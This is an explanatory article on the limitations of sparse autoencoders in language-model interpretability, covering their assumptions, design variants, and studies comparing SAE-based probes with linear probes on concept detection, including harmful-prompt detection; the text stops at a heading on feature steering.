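# Limitations of Sparse Autoencoders as Interpretability Tools

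## What a sparse autoencoder is and what it assumes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person could name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, took up the method in 2023, and it soon became a standard tool. Since 2025, a series of critical results has put its value in dispute. Much of that dispute stems from assumptions made before training starts.

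### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. SAE researchers mostly collect activations from the residual stream, which is the running total to which each layer adds its output, and from the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block inside each layer. The MLP applies a nonlinear function separately to each of its units, which are called neurons.

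Interpreting a model by reading its neurons one at a time often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The favoured explanation is superposition, in which a model has more features than dimensions. A feature here is a variable that the model represents, whether or not anyone has found it. Each feature gets its own direction in the activation space, and the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why this could work geometrically. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The paper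 also demonstrates superposition in tiny networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from four inputs in five, the network stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent from nine inputs in ten, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but this interference stays small as long as few features are active together.

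Whether large language models do the same is less certain. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, since they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a model has a single on-off neuron and the text has four equally common features, never present together, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although nothing in this model is in superposition.

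### The linear representation hypothesis

SAEs build on one formula from this picture. For an activation x with n numbers,

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where each fⱼ is the direction of one feature and aⱼ is that feature's strength on the current token. There are many more features than dimensions (m is much larger than n), the strengths are never negative, and nearly all of them are zero on any one token. The claim that activations are weighted sums of feature directions is the linear representation hypothesis; that few weights are non-zero is a further assumption, sparsity. Elhage and colleagues point out that a feature can be as complicated a function of the text as one likes. Only the step from strengths to activation has to be a sum. Nor does the formula guarantee that a linear function can read each strength back out of x, which is a separate question.

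In the weak version of the hypothesis, some concepts have their own directions, while in the strong version all of them do. In their survey, Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version across many models but list a good number of counterexamples to the strong one. An SAE relies on the strong version because it has to account for the whole activation. Anything the model stores in another form ends up in the reconstruction error or spread across directions that do not correspond to it.

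### Encoder, decoder and loss

Recovering the strengths from x means solving for m unknowns with only n equations, so infinitely many combinations of directions add up to x. Sparsity makes recovery possible because very few of these combinations use only a handful of directions. Finding the sparsest one exactly is still very hard to compute in general, and classical methods run a new search for every activation. An SAE replaces the search with one fixed step. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because it could handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger solver might find features that the model itself, built from equally simple steps, could not access.

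The standard SAE has two parts and a loss:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first line is the encoder. Each row of W_enc corresponds to one unit of the SAE, called a latent. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a latent fires only when its value before the ReLU is positive. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂. The columns together form the dictionary, and the number of columns is the SAE's width. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the latents' values, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity.

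Researchers want to keep the number of active latents low (its average over inputs is the L0), but a count gives no useful gradient for training. They penalise the sum of the latents' values (the L1 norm) instead, which has two side effects. First, halving every latent's value while doubling every decoder direction lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers usually fix the decoder directions at length one. Second, the penalty causes shrinkage, meaning that latents underestimate the strength of features. For a single latent whose direction is exactly right and a feature with true strength a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is lowest at z = a − λ/2, so the estimate z is too low however long training runs. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed shrinkage by splitting the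 encoder into a part that determines whether a latent fires and a part that estimates how strongly, and penalising only the first. Their SAEs needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

The designs that recur in the literature differ mainly in how they keep the code sparse:

- A ReLU SAE is the version above, in which the L1 penalty alone holds the number of active latents down.
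- A TopK SAE, the choice of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the k largest latents on each token, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty.
- A BatchTopK SAE, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the same budget to a whole batch, so that one token can use a single latent and another more than eighty.
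- A JumpReLU SAE, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a threshold for each latent, leaves values above it untouched, and penalises the count itself by way of an estimated gradient.
- A Matryoshka SAE, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each to reconstruct the activation alone, which discourages specialised latents from taking over the work of general ones.

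The usual score for reconstruction is explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the SAE's average squared error to the error from always guessing the mean activation. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean. A stricter test puts x̂ back into the model in place of x and checks how much worse the model predicts text. How good the result looks depends heavily on the baseline. When Gao and colleagues ran this test with a 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4, the reconstruction preserved 98.2% of the model's performance, on a scale where setting the activation to zero counts as 0%. But GPT-4 running on the reconstruction predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

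### Three features in a plane

A case small enough to check by hand shows both what the encoder does and where it goes wrong. Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, as unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, 0.866), f₃ = (−½, −0.866)

Elhage and colleagues saw their toy networks form triangles like this one, among other arrangements. To favor the SAE, we can set its three decoder directions to exactly f₁, f₂ and f₃ and all its biases to zero. Its encoder uses the same three vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used this arrangement, called tied weights, for real models. Each latent then computes the dot product of x with its own direction and outputs zero if the result is negative. The dot product of any two different features is −½.

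Suppose only the first feature is active, at strength 2, so x = 2f₁ = (2, 0). The dot products are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU removes the two negative values, which come from interference between features. The latents are then 2, 0 and 0, and the reconstruction is exactly 2f₁.

When the first two features are both active at strength 1, the input is x = f₁ + f₂ = (½, 0.866), a vector of length one. The first latent gets 1 from its own feature and −½ from the other, for a total of ½. By symmetry, the second latent is also ½. The third gets −1, so it outputs 0. The reconstruction is ½f₁ + ½f₂, half the true vector. The SAE has the right dictionary and the right latents fired, but both strengths are half what they should be. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the strengths for this input but make them wrong for the previous one.

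The same triangle shows why sparsity is needed. The three vectors add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change x. For example, strengths of (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) give the same activation, so no amount of data about x can distinguish them. We can choose the first only by assuming that few features are active.

That assumption can also mislead. If we add a fourth latent that points along f₁ + f₂ and let only the largest latent fire (a TopK SAE with k = 1), the SAE reconstructs both inputs without error, using one latent each time, although its fourth direction is not a feature of the model. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues give an everyday example: using one latent for "red triangle" is sparser than using two for "red" and "triangle", even if the model treats colour and shape separately. An SAE can therefore reconstruct badly even when it has every true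 feature, and perfect reconstruction does not rule out a false one.

### Probes, steering and automated interpretation

The main alternative to an SAE is the linear probe, a much older and simpler tool. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one concept, meaning a property of the input that a person can put into words. To detect "this text is in French", a researcher collects texts with and without French, runs them through the model, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·x + b is high when the activation x comes from a French text. An SAE probe uses the values of a few SAE latents instead of the raw activation. In the simplest version, which Gao and colleagues ran on 61 labelled datasets, the researcher fits a classifier to each latent separately and keeps the best one.

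Studies often score such classifiers by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For a classifier that detects French, an AUC of 0.9 means that a random French text scores higher than a random non-French text nine times in ten.

A probe is a *supervised* method, since a person picks the concept and supplies the labels before training. An SAE is *unsupervised*. It trains on unlabeled activations, and nobody knows what its latents will respond to until training ends. An SAE probe combines the two by using labels to choose latents from a dictionary learned without them. A fair comparison has to account for this difference, because a supervised method has the advantage whenever the concept is fixed and labels exist, but it cannot help someone who does not yet know what to look for.

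Latents come without labels, and a sparse autoencoder can have thousands or millions of them, so another language model usually works out what each one responds to. In this process, called automated interpretation, the model reads texts on which a latent fires and writes a short description. Cunningham and colleagues scored the descriptions with a procedure from earlier work on neurons, in which a language model given only the description predicts how strongly the latent will fire on new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Scores varied widely among the first five latents in one of their dictionaries. The description "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worthless, while one built around the number 5 scored 0.57. On average, their latents scored well above single neurons in the early layers but had little advantage in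 the last layer.

A description that is too broad can still get a high score. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well because it covered every case in which the unit fired, and the scoring gave little weight to the many other uses of the word where the unit did not fire.

Steering tests a latent through its effects by altering the model's activations while it runs to change its output. With an SAE, the researcher chooses a new value for a latent, multiplies the difference from the old value by the latent's decoder direction, and adds the result to the activation. Bricken and colleagues did this with a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those on which the latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. They gave the model a list of the numbers from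 1 to 10, held the latent at its highest observed value, and sampled the continuation to check that it shifted towards Arabic. Such a test provides some evidence about the latent because SAE training does not use the model's output. If changing the latent affects that output in the way its description predicts, the latent reflects more than a pattern in the text. Researchers can also steer without an SAE, using a direction from a probe or the average difference between two sets of activations.

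### From 2023 to the negative results

Barez and colleagues trace the idea of sparse codes to neuroscientists who proposed, as early as 1961, that brains represent information with a few active signals at a time. In the 1990s that proposal prompted work on breaking natural images into such signals. The use of sparse codes on language models took off in the autumn of 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues applied SAEs to small open models and Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained an SAE on 8 billion activations to break a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents. Both groups reported units far easier to interpret than neurons. In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in commercial use, and OpenAI followed with GPT-4. Scaling up could leave many latents unused. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest SAE ever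 fired, while their own training recipe left just 7% dead. Also in 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, an open collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, which let outsiders test the method without paying for the training. A second collection, for Gemma 3, came out in 2025. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recount how two large evaluations in 2025, by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, found that simple baselines beat SAEs at detecting and steering chosen concepts, after which DeepMind's interpretability team made SAEs a lower priority. Other critics reported that SAEs learn distorted features and depend heavily on settings and random starting points.

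### Five separate claims

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs against these results by arguing that the evaluations covered only concepts chosen in advance, and that the strength of SAEs lies in finding concepts nobody had chosen. Whatever the merits of that defence, it only makes sense if "SAEs work" can mean more than one thing. It can mean at least five, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next:

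1. *An SAE reconstructs activations well.* Explained variance at a given L0 measures this directly.
2. *It recovers the features that the model uses.* With synthetic data, where the experimenter has chosen the features, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, check this by comparing each true direction with the nearest decoder direction. For a real language model nobody has the list of true features, so the evidence has to be indirect.
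3. *Its features are stable.* A second training run, from a different random start or at a different width, should yield largely the same dictionary.
4. *It helps with tasks on known concepts.* The test is whether it detects or steers a given concept better than a probe, a prompt or some other cheap method.
5. *It discovers unknown concepts.* The concept itself may be perfectly familiar. In an example from Peng and colleagues, everybody knows what surprise is, and the discovery is that surprise predicts which headlines people click on.

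## Detecting known concepts: comparison with linear probes

The claim that SAEs help with tasks on known concepts is the easiest of the five to test, because the test doesn't require a list of the model's true features. A researcher trains an SAE probe and a linear probe on the same labelled examples and compares them on new text. There was a decent reason to expect the SAE probe to do better. A linear probe can use any weighted mixture of the thousands of numbers in a large model's activation, including mixtures that fit the training examples by relying on something other than the concept. If an SAE has sorted the activation into meaningful latents, a classifier limited to a handful of them has fewer ways to make this mistake.

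### A test on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports the broadest version of this comparison. It uses 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text. Some questions are easy, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room" or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Others are hard, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. The texts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the average test set has 1,945 examples.

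The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B and its Gemma Scope SAEs. Every classifier used only the activation at the last token, which the model computes from the whole text. To build an SAE probe, the researchers passed that activation through the encoder and ranked the latents by how much their average value differed between positive and negative examples. They kept the top 16 or 128 latents and fitted a logistic regression to them. They tried five methods on the raw activations: logistic regression (the ordinary linear probe), logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

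In a first sweep over the available SAEs, probes did better when they used more latents and when the SAEs were less sparse, which did not support the idea that sparsity helps. Dictionary width made little difference.

For the main comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of methods who tries each one, keeps whichever has the best AUC on validation data, and applies it to the test set. They ran this procedure once with the five baselines and once with SAE probes added. The difference in test AUC measures how much SAE probes help someone who already has the other methods. With plenty of clean, balanced data, SAE probes had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered average test performance.

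Adding a method to the options can make results worse because the choice among them rests on validation data. A method that scores well there by chance can displace a better one, and each added method makes this more likely. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that this may put SAE probes at a disadvantage, since they added several at once. But they also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the SAE probe still performed worse.

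The choice of layer could also matter. Every experiment used layer 20 because the baselines did best there. A concept that has its own latent at one layer may be spread over many latents at another, which would hurt a probe limited to 16 latents more than a probe that uses the whole activation. A fairer comparison would have used the best layer for each method.

### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and shifted data

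Dense probes work best when labels are plentiful and clean, so Kantamneni and colleagues made the task harder in four ways. They cut the training set to as few as 2 examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. They also tested covariate shift on eight datasets by changing the test text, for instance by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

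SAE probes gave no average improvement at any training-set size or class ratio. The quiver procedure still selected them for up to 40 datasets in a given setting, partly because tiny datasets produced many ties on validation, which the researchers broke in favour of SAEs. For flipped labels and shifted text, the researchers instead compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression, because validation data that is mislabelled or doesn't resemble the test set isn't a reliable basis for choosing a method. Logistic regression did better on average in both settings.

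One of the shifted datasets shows how an SAE probe can fail. The probe for the phrase "living room" had a latent whose automated description was about mentions of living rooms or parlours. On its own, this latent scored an AUC of 0.99 on English text, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. They then had a language model translate the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent responded more strongly to English than to any of the others, and not at all to French. The latent was closer to a detector for the English words than to the general detector for living rooms that its description suggested.

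The researchers also considered another explanation, that the probes relied on latents with only an accidental link to the task. For three of the shifted tasks, they had a language model rank the top eight latents by relevance from their descriptions, then dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another but did not on the third, and the gains were small compared with the drop caused by the shift. The ranking was also unreliable. In the living-room task, the model ranked a latent described as being about laboratory equipment last, but that latent had the highest AUC of the eight on the French text, 0.65.

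A replication on Llama-3.1-8B, using TopK SAEs from a different group, gave the same overall result for ordinary, scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data, but did not cover shifted text. Newer SAE designs had only slightly higher probing scores on Gemma-2-2B, and the trend across eight designs, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka SAEs, was not statistically significant.

### How pooling changes the verdict

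Two earlier reports had found an advantage for SAEs. In one, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to flag prompts related to biological weapons. They used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling) instead of only its value at the last token. With max-pooling, classifiers on latents matched or slightly beat classifiers on raw activations on synthetic test prompts. The latents' advantage was largest on prompts that the team had translated into other languages or re-encoded, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.90 for raw activations. On prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better. The team had trained its SAEs on extra biology text. It called raw activations a strong baseline and asked readers to treat the findings like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

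Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline in that report was weaker than it looked, because it max-pooled the raw activations too. Max-pooling suits latents. A latent is zero on most tokens, so its highest value shows whether the concept turned up anywhere. A single coordinate of a raw activation usually has no meaning by itself, and taking the maximum of each one separately stitches together numbers from different tokens into a vector that the model never computed. A better way to pool raw activations is to learn where to look. For a text with activations x₁, x₂ and so on, an attention-pooled probe computes

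score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Training fits two vectors, q and v. The vector q sets each token's weight, and v measures how strongly the concept is present at that token.

Changing the pooling method on each side changed the result, in tests on 60 of the datasets:

| SAE probe | Baseline | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
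| Better of last-token and max-pooled | Better of last-token and attention-pooled | 8.7% |

In the middle row, SAEs with pooling appear competitive on a fifth of tasks, but more than half of that advantage disappears once the baseline also has access to the whole text. The percentages can't come from counts out of 60, but they match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the whole change may depend on a handful of datasets.

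The other positive report has a similar asymmetry, because its SAE classifier used every token while the probe on raw activations saw only the last. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested Gemma 2 models on jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic messages in several languages. They summed each latent's values over all tokens, converted the totals to ones and zeros, and trained a logistic regression on the entire dictionary. On multilingual toxicity, this classifier reached an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the probe. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.) When the SAE classifier was trained on English and tested on other languages, its F1 was 15–20% lower than when it was trained in the same language.

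Pooling may not explain the whole disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that the studies also differ in their classifiers, in which latents they keep and in how they represent them, and that no experiment has isolated the cause of every difference. Kantamneni and colleagues directly tested one way of changing the representation, and found that converting max-pooled latents to ones and zeros made their probes worse. Gallifant and colleagues found that using the full dictionary beat selecting a few latents at its best but not on average. Their study leaves open whether the SAE classifier would also have beaten an attention-pooled probe.

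### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent study

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published their own negative results on SAEs, which they had spent much of the previous year working on. They wanted a task that mattered to people outside interpretability, so they chose detecting whether a user's prompt to a chat model asks for something harmful. A prompt counted as harmful even when a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its refusals, had worked.

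The team expected an SAE probe to do no better than a linear probe on familiar data, where labels give the linear probe an advantage, but hoped it would do better on out-of-distribution data. They reasoned that if latents match the model's own concepts, a probe that depends on a few of them should pick up the essential ones and ignore incidental features of the training data. Their shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from different sources than the 4,046 training prompts, including jailbreaks absent from training and harmless prompts that look harmful.

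The linear probe scored an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training set. Probes with several latents did better, and five latents closed most of the gap on unshifted data. Contrary to the team's prediction, though, the performance of these probes dropped more than the linear probe's when the data shifted.

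The original SAEs were trained on web text, not real conversations, so they might have lacked latents specific to chat. Smith and colleagues therefore fine-tuned them on conversations from the chat model. This improved the probes but closed only about half of the gap. Max-pooling, which had mattered so much in the Anthropic report, made little difference here. The team thinks the model gathers information about harmfulness at the end of the user's turn, so a probe at that position misses little of it.

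In a further test, the team trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. These probes were free to use every latent at once. The table shows how much performance they lost compared with probes on the original:

| SAE | Training data | Familiar test data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

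The loss is negligible on familiar data, so testing only on that data would not reveal the larger loss on shifted data. There, the AUC drops from 0.999 to roughly 0.95 or 0.96, which means that the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one about once in 20 or 25 pairs instead of once in a thousand.

The comparison somewhat understates the value of SAEs, because the team had used SAE latents to find and remove some misleading formatting differences from its training data, which also helped the linear probe. The study is also not fully independent confirmation of the 113-dataset result. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both studies, and both rely on Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

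### The decision to deprioritise SAE research

Along with these results, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind announced that they were, for the time being, giving lower priority to "fundamental SAE research", meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. They would keep using SAEs as one tool among others. They wrote that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably over-invested in them, but they did not consider SAEs useless or think everyone should stop working on them.

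The team based its decision on more than the probing study, which it called disheartening but not enough by itself to justify a change of course. It also cited the 113-dataset study, negative results on steering and on removing knowledge from models, known defects of SAEs, and the shortage of convincing successes. It recommended that researchers who carried on work less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on finding out why SAEs fall short on practical tasks. It was open to returning to the subject if someone made real progress on the core problems.

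The team has since kept roughly the same position. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) says the prediction that sparse SAE probes would generalise better was largely false. It calls SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery but recommends building a dataset whenever there is a clear thing to study. By then the team had also given up the complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda described himself as "a big convert to probes". He and Smith have continued to publish on SAEs for other purposes. They co-authored *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which uses latents to analyse large collections of text and reports lower costs than using language models for the same job.

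### Comparisons since, and what they cost

The clearest result in favour of SAE probes comes from a commercial system. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (Nguyen et al., 2025) describes a filter that the interpretability company Goodfire built for Rakuten, a Japanese technology group. The filter flags names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to Rakuten's AI agent. For privacy reasons, the team could train it only on synthetic messages, but it had to work on real ones. Classifiers on SAE latents found more of the personal information in real messages than classifiers on raw activations did, including attention probes that the team had tuned extensively. Rakuten deployed the SAE version.

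Goodfire was surprised by this and offered several possible reasons. The shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than those in earlier studies. The SAE was small, with 8 latents per dimension of the activation instead of the usual 32. The task was to label individual tokens rather than whole prompts, and much of the text was in Japanese, which the underlying model handles less well. The advantage disappeared in a separate test on English-only data from the training distribution. The evidence also comes from the company that built the product, and the winning classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so its success doesn't show that a few interpretable latents are enough.

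One argument for the SAE probe was its cost, which was about 10 times lower than GPT-5 Mini's and about 500 times lower than Claude Opus 4.1's at comparable accuracy. But Goodfire notes that the savings apply equally to probes on raw activations. The SAE probe scored an F1 of 96%, while Llama 3.1 8B, the small model whose activations it read, reached only 51% when prompted to do the same task. However, a fine-tuned language model much smaller than Llama matched the SAE probe when a detection had to cover the exact piece of personal information, and beat it when covering half was enough.

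Running an SAE probe takes only slightly more compute than running a linear probe when the model's own computation is included. Goodfire's SAE has 32,768 latents on activations of 4,096 numbers, so its encoder performs about 134 million multiplications per token, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe. The model itself performs around 8 billion, so the SAE adds less than 2%. Training the SAE takes more compute than running it, and is worthwhile only if its owner uses it for many tasks or for something that a linear probe cannot do.

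Research in 2026 has mostly confirmed the earlier ranking. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compared methods on familiar data from eight text-classification datasets and found that SAE latents sometimes matched raw activations, at 92.21 each in one comparison, but never beat them. A slower way of computing sparse codes did beat raw activations, which suggests that the SAE's encoder is part of the problem. Outside language, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted errors in a physics model's direction estimates with an AUC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the validation test for that task. The 113 datasets have become a standard benchmark. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), for example, uses them to score a new dictionary-learning method.

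### Could an SAE probe have won at all?

One response to all this is that the contest was rigged from the start. A reader who commented on the post by Smith and colleagues pointed out that an SAE computes its latents from the activation and reconstructs it imperfectly, so the latents must contain less information than the activation did. Information theory has a precise version of this argument. If C is the concept, x the activation, z the latents and x̂ the reconstruction, then

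I(C; x̂) ≤ I(C; z) ≤ I(C; x)

where I(C; x) measures how much x reveals about C. Whatever a classifier can work out from the latents, some classifier could also work out from the activation, by running the encoder first.

This is correct, but it concerns the best possible classifier of any kind, whereas a linear probe is restricted to linear functions of the activation. Because the encoder contains a ReLU, a linear function of the latents can separate examples that no linear function of the activation can. For example, suppose the concept is "any of the three features is active", using the three features in a plane from the previous section. The positive examples are 2f₁, 2f₂ and 2f₃, and the negative example is the zero vector. Since the three directions add up to zero, a linear probe's average score for the positive examples always equals its score for the negative one, so the probe cannot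 rank all three above the negative example. The sum of the three latents can, because it equals 2 for each positive example and 0 for the negative one.

The inequality also assumes that the classifier is known, but in practice it has to be learned from labels. When there are fewer labelled examples than activation dimensions, a linear probe can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of which are wrong. Discarding irrelevant information could then help. If one latent tracked the concept exactly, a few examples would be enough to set a threshold on it.

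But the researcher also needs labels to find that latent. If 131,000 latents each fired on a random 1% of texts, about 13 would by chance fire on both of two positive examples and neither of two negative ones. So we can't tell from theory which method should do better when labels are scarce. In the experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, which used as few as 2 training examples, SAE probes had no advantage on average.

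Labels are also seldom scarce for both classes. Someone who wants to catch a rare kind of misbehaviour may have three examples of it and thousands of normal behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this case with linear, attention and SAE probes, among others. With 1 to 10 positive examples, training the five best probes on all the available negatives, rather than only as many negatives as positives, raised the AUC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on a test of honesty. The extra negatives make up for some of the missing positives, which leaves less for an SAE to contribute.

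### What losing to a probe proves

The DeepMind study could be used to argue that SAEs have not recovered the model's concepts. If they had, a probe on a few latents should generalise better than a dense one, but it generalises worse. This argument is valid, so its conclusion holds if both premises are true.

Most of the evidence suggests that sparse probes generalise worse, but that evidence is limited. One study used eight shifted datasets and the other a single task, and the Anthropic and Goodfire results suggest the opposite. The premise that sparse probes would generalise better if SAEs recovered the concepts is even less certain. Smith and colleagues believed it when they began, and afterwards listed four explanations for their result, only two of which involve a defective SAE.

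People defined the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts, and it may not correspond to a combination of a few of the model's concepts. If so, even a perfect SAE would need many latents to reproduce it. The team still considers this a problem for SAEs, because harmful intent is the kind of concept that people want to detect.

A perfect SAE might also fail because its dictionary represents misleading cues as well as it represents the real signal. If harmful prompts in the training data tend to lack question marks, and the model represents question marks, then a complete dictionary will contain a question-mark latent. A probe limited to five latents can still use that one. This seems the most serious objection to the premise, because sparsity favours cues that are simple in the model's representation, whether or not they generalise to new data.

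An SAE may also detect concepts less well than a probe because it learned them in a distorted form or missed some of them entirely. The English-only "living room" latent may be an example of distortion, but it could also accurately capture the model's representation of the English phrase. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) gives clearer evidence because it uses synthetic activations whose features are all known. Every concept to be detected is one of these features, so none is too complicated for a perfect SAE. Linear probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Imperfect learning alone can therefore produce a gap, at least on familiar data with plentiful labels.

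Smith and colleagues suspect that several of these causes are at work together. Samuel Marks, another interpretability researcher, went further in a public exchange with Nanda, saying he expects that sparse probes might generalise no better than dense ones even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, rather than anything specific to SAEs. He suggested a fairer test, in which a person would use the descriptions of latents to decide which ones the probe may use. The pruning experiment on the shifted datasets was a small step towards this test, using a language model instead of a person, and its results were mixed.

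Marks also distinguished two lessons from a simple baseline doing well. The first is that the task was easier than it seemed, so an SAE's earlier success on it was less impressive. The second is that fewer tasks call for interpretability than people had hoped. He doesn't consider a linear probe used only as a classifier to be an interpretability method, because nobody looks at what its direction means. An SAE's loss to such a probe should therefore lower expectations for interpretability in general more than for SAEs in particular. Nanda replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs. He would have been content with a close second, but a large gap suggests to him that the SAE lacks the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAE is poor.

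Marks has the stronger argument about sparse probes, but his objection does not apply to the reconstruction test. The probe in that test was not sparse, so it could use everything the SAE had preserved. If the SAE had captured the activation completely, the reconstruction would have equalled the original and the probe's score would not have dropped. It dropped by 0.048, or 0.039 after fine-tuning. This is direct evidence that these SAEs leave out or distort something that matters for this concept on new data. It does not show whether the latents they did find correspond to real features of the model.

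To address that question, the commenter who raised the information-loss argument proposed predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of predicting human labels. An SAE may have found the model's own notion of harm, which differs slightly from the one in the labels. A probe built on that latent would then score badly against the labels even if the latent captured the model's notion accurately. Predicting behavior would avoid this mismatch. Gallifant and colleagues had already tried something similar by predicting whether a Gemma model would answer factual questions correctly, and latents generally worked better than last-token activations. But latents from a 2-billion-parameter model predicted a 9-billion-parameter model's answers about as well as the larger model's own latents did. The classifiers may therefore have been detecting how hard each question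 was, which is a property of the text rather than of the model answering it.

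## Steering and editing models: comparison with prompting and supervised methods

A classifier reads activations without changing them, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether the model uses the information the classifier reads. Steering, which changes a latent while the model runs, tests this more directly. In Anthropic's best-known SAE demonstration, strengthening one latent steered Claude 3 Sonnet towards talking about the Golden Gate Bridge. However, SAEs face a stronger alternative in steering than in detection, because a user can prompt a model to write about a topic such as baseball.

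### How feature steering works

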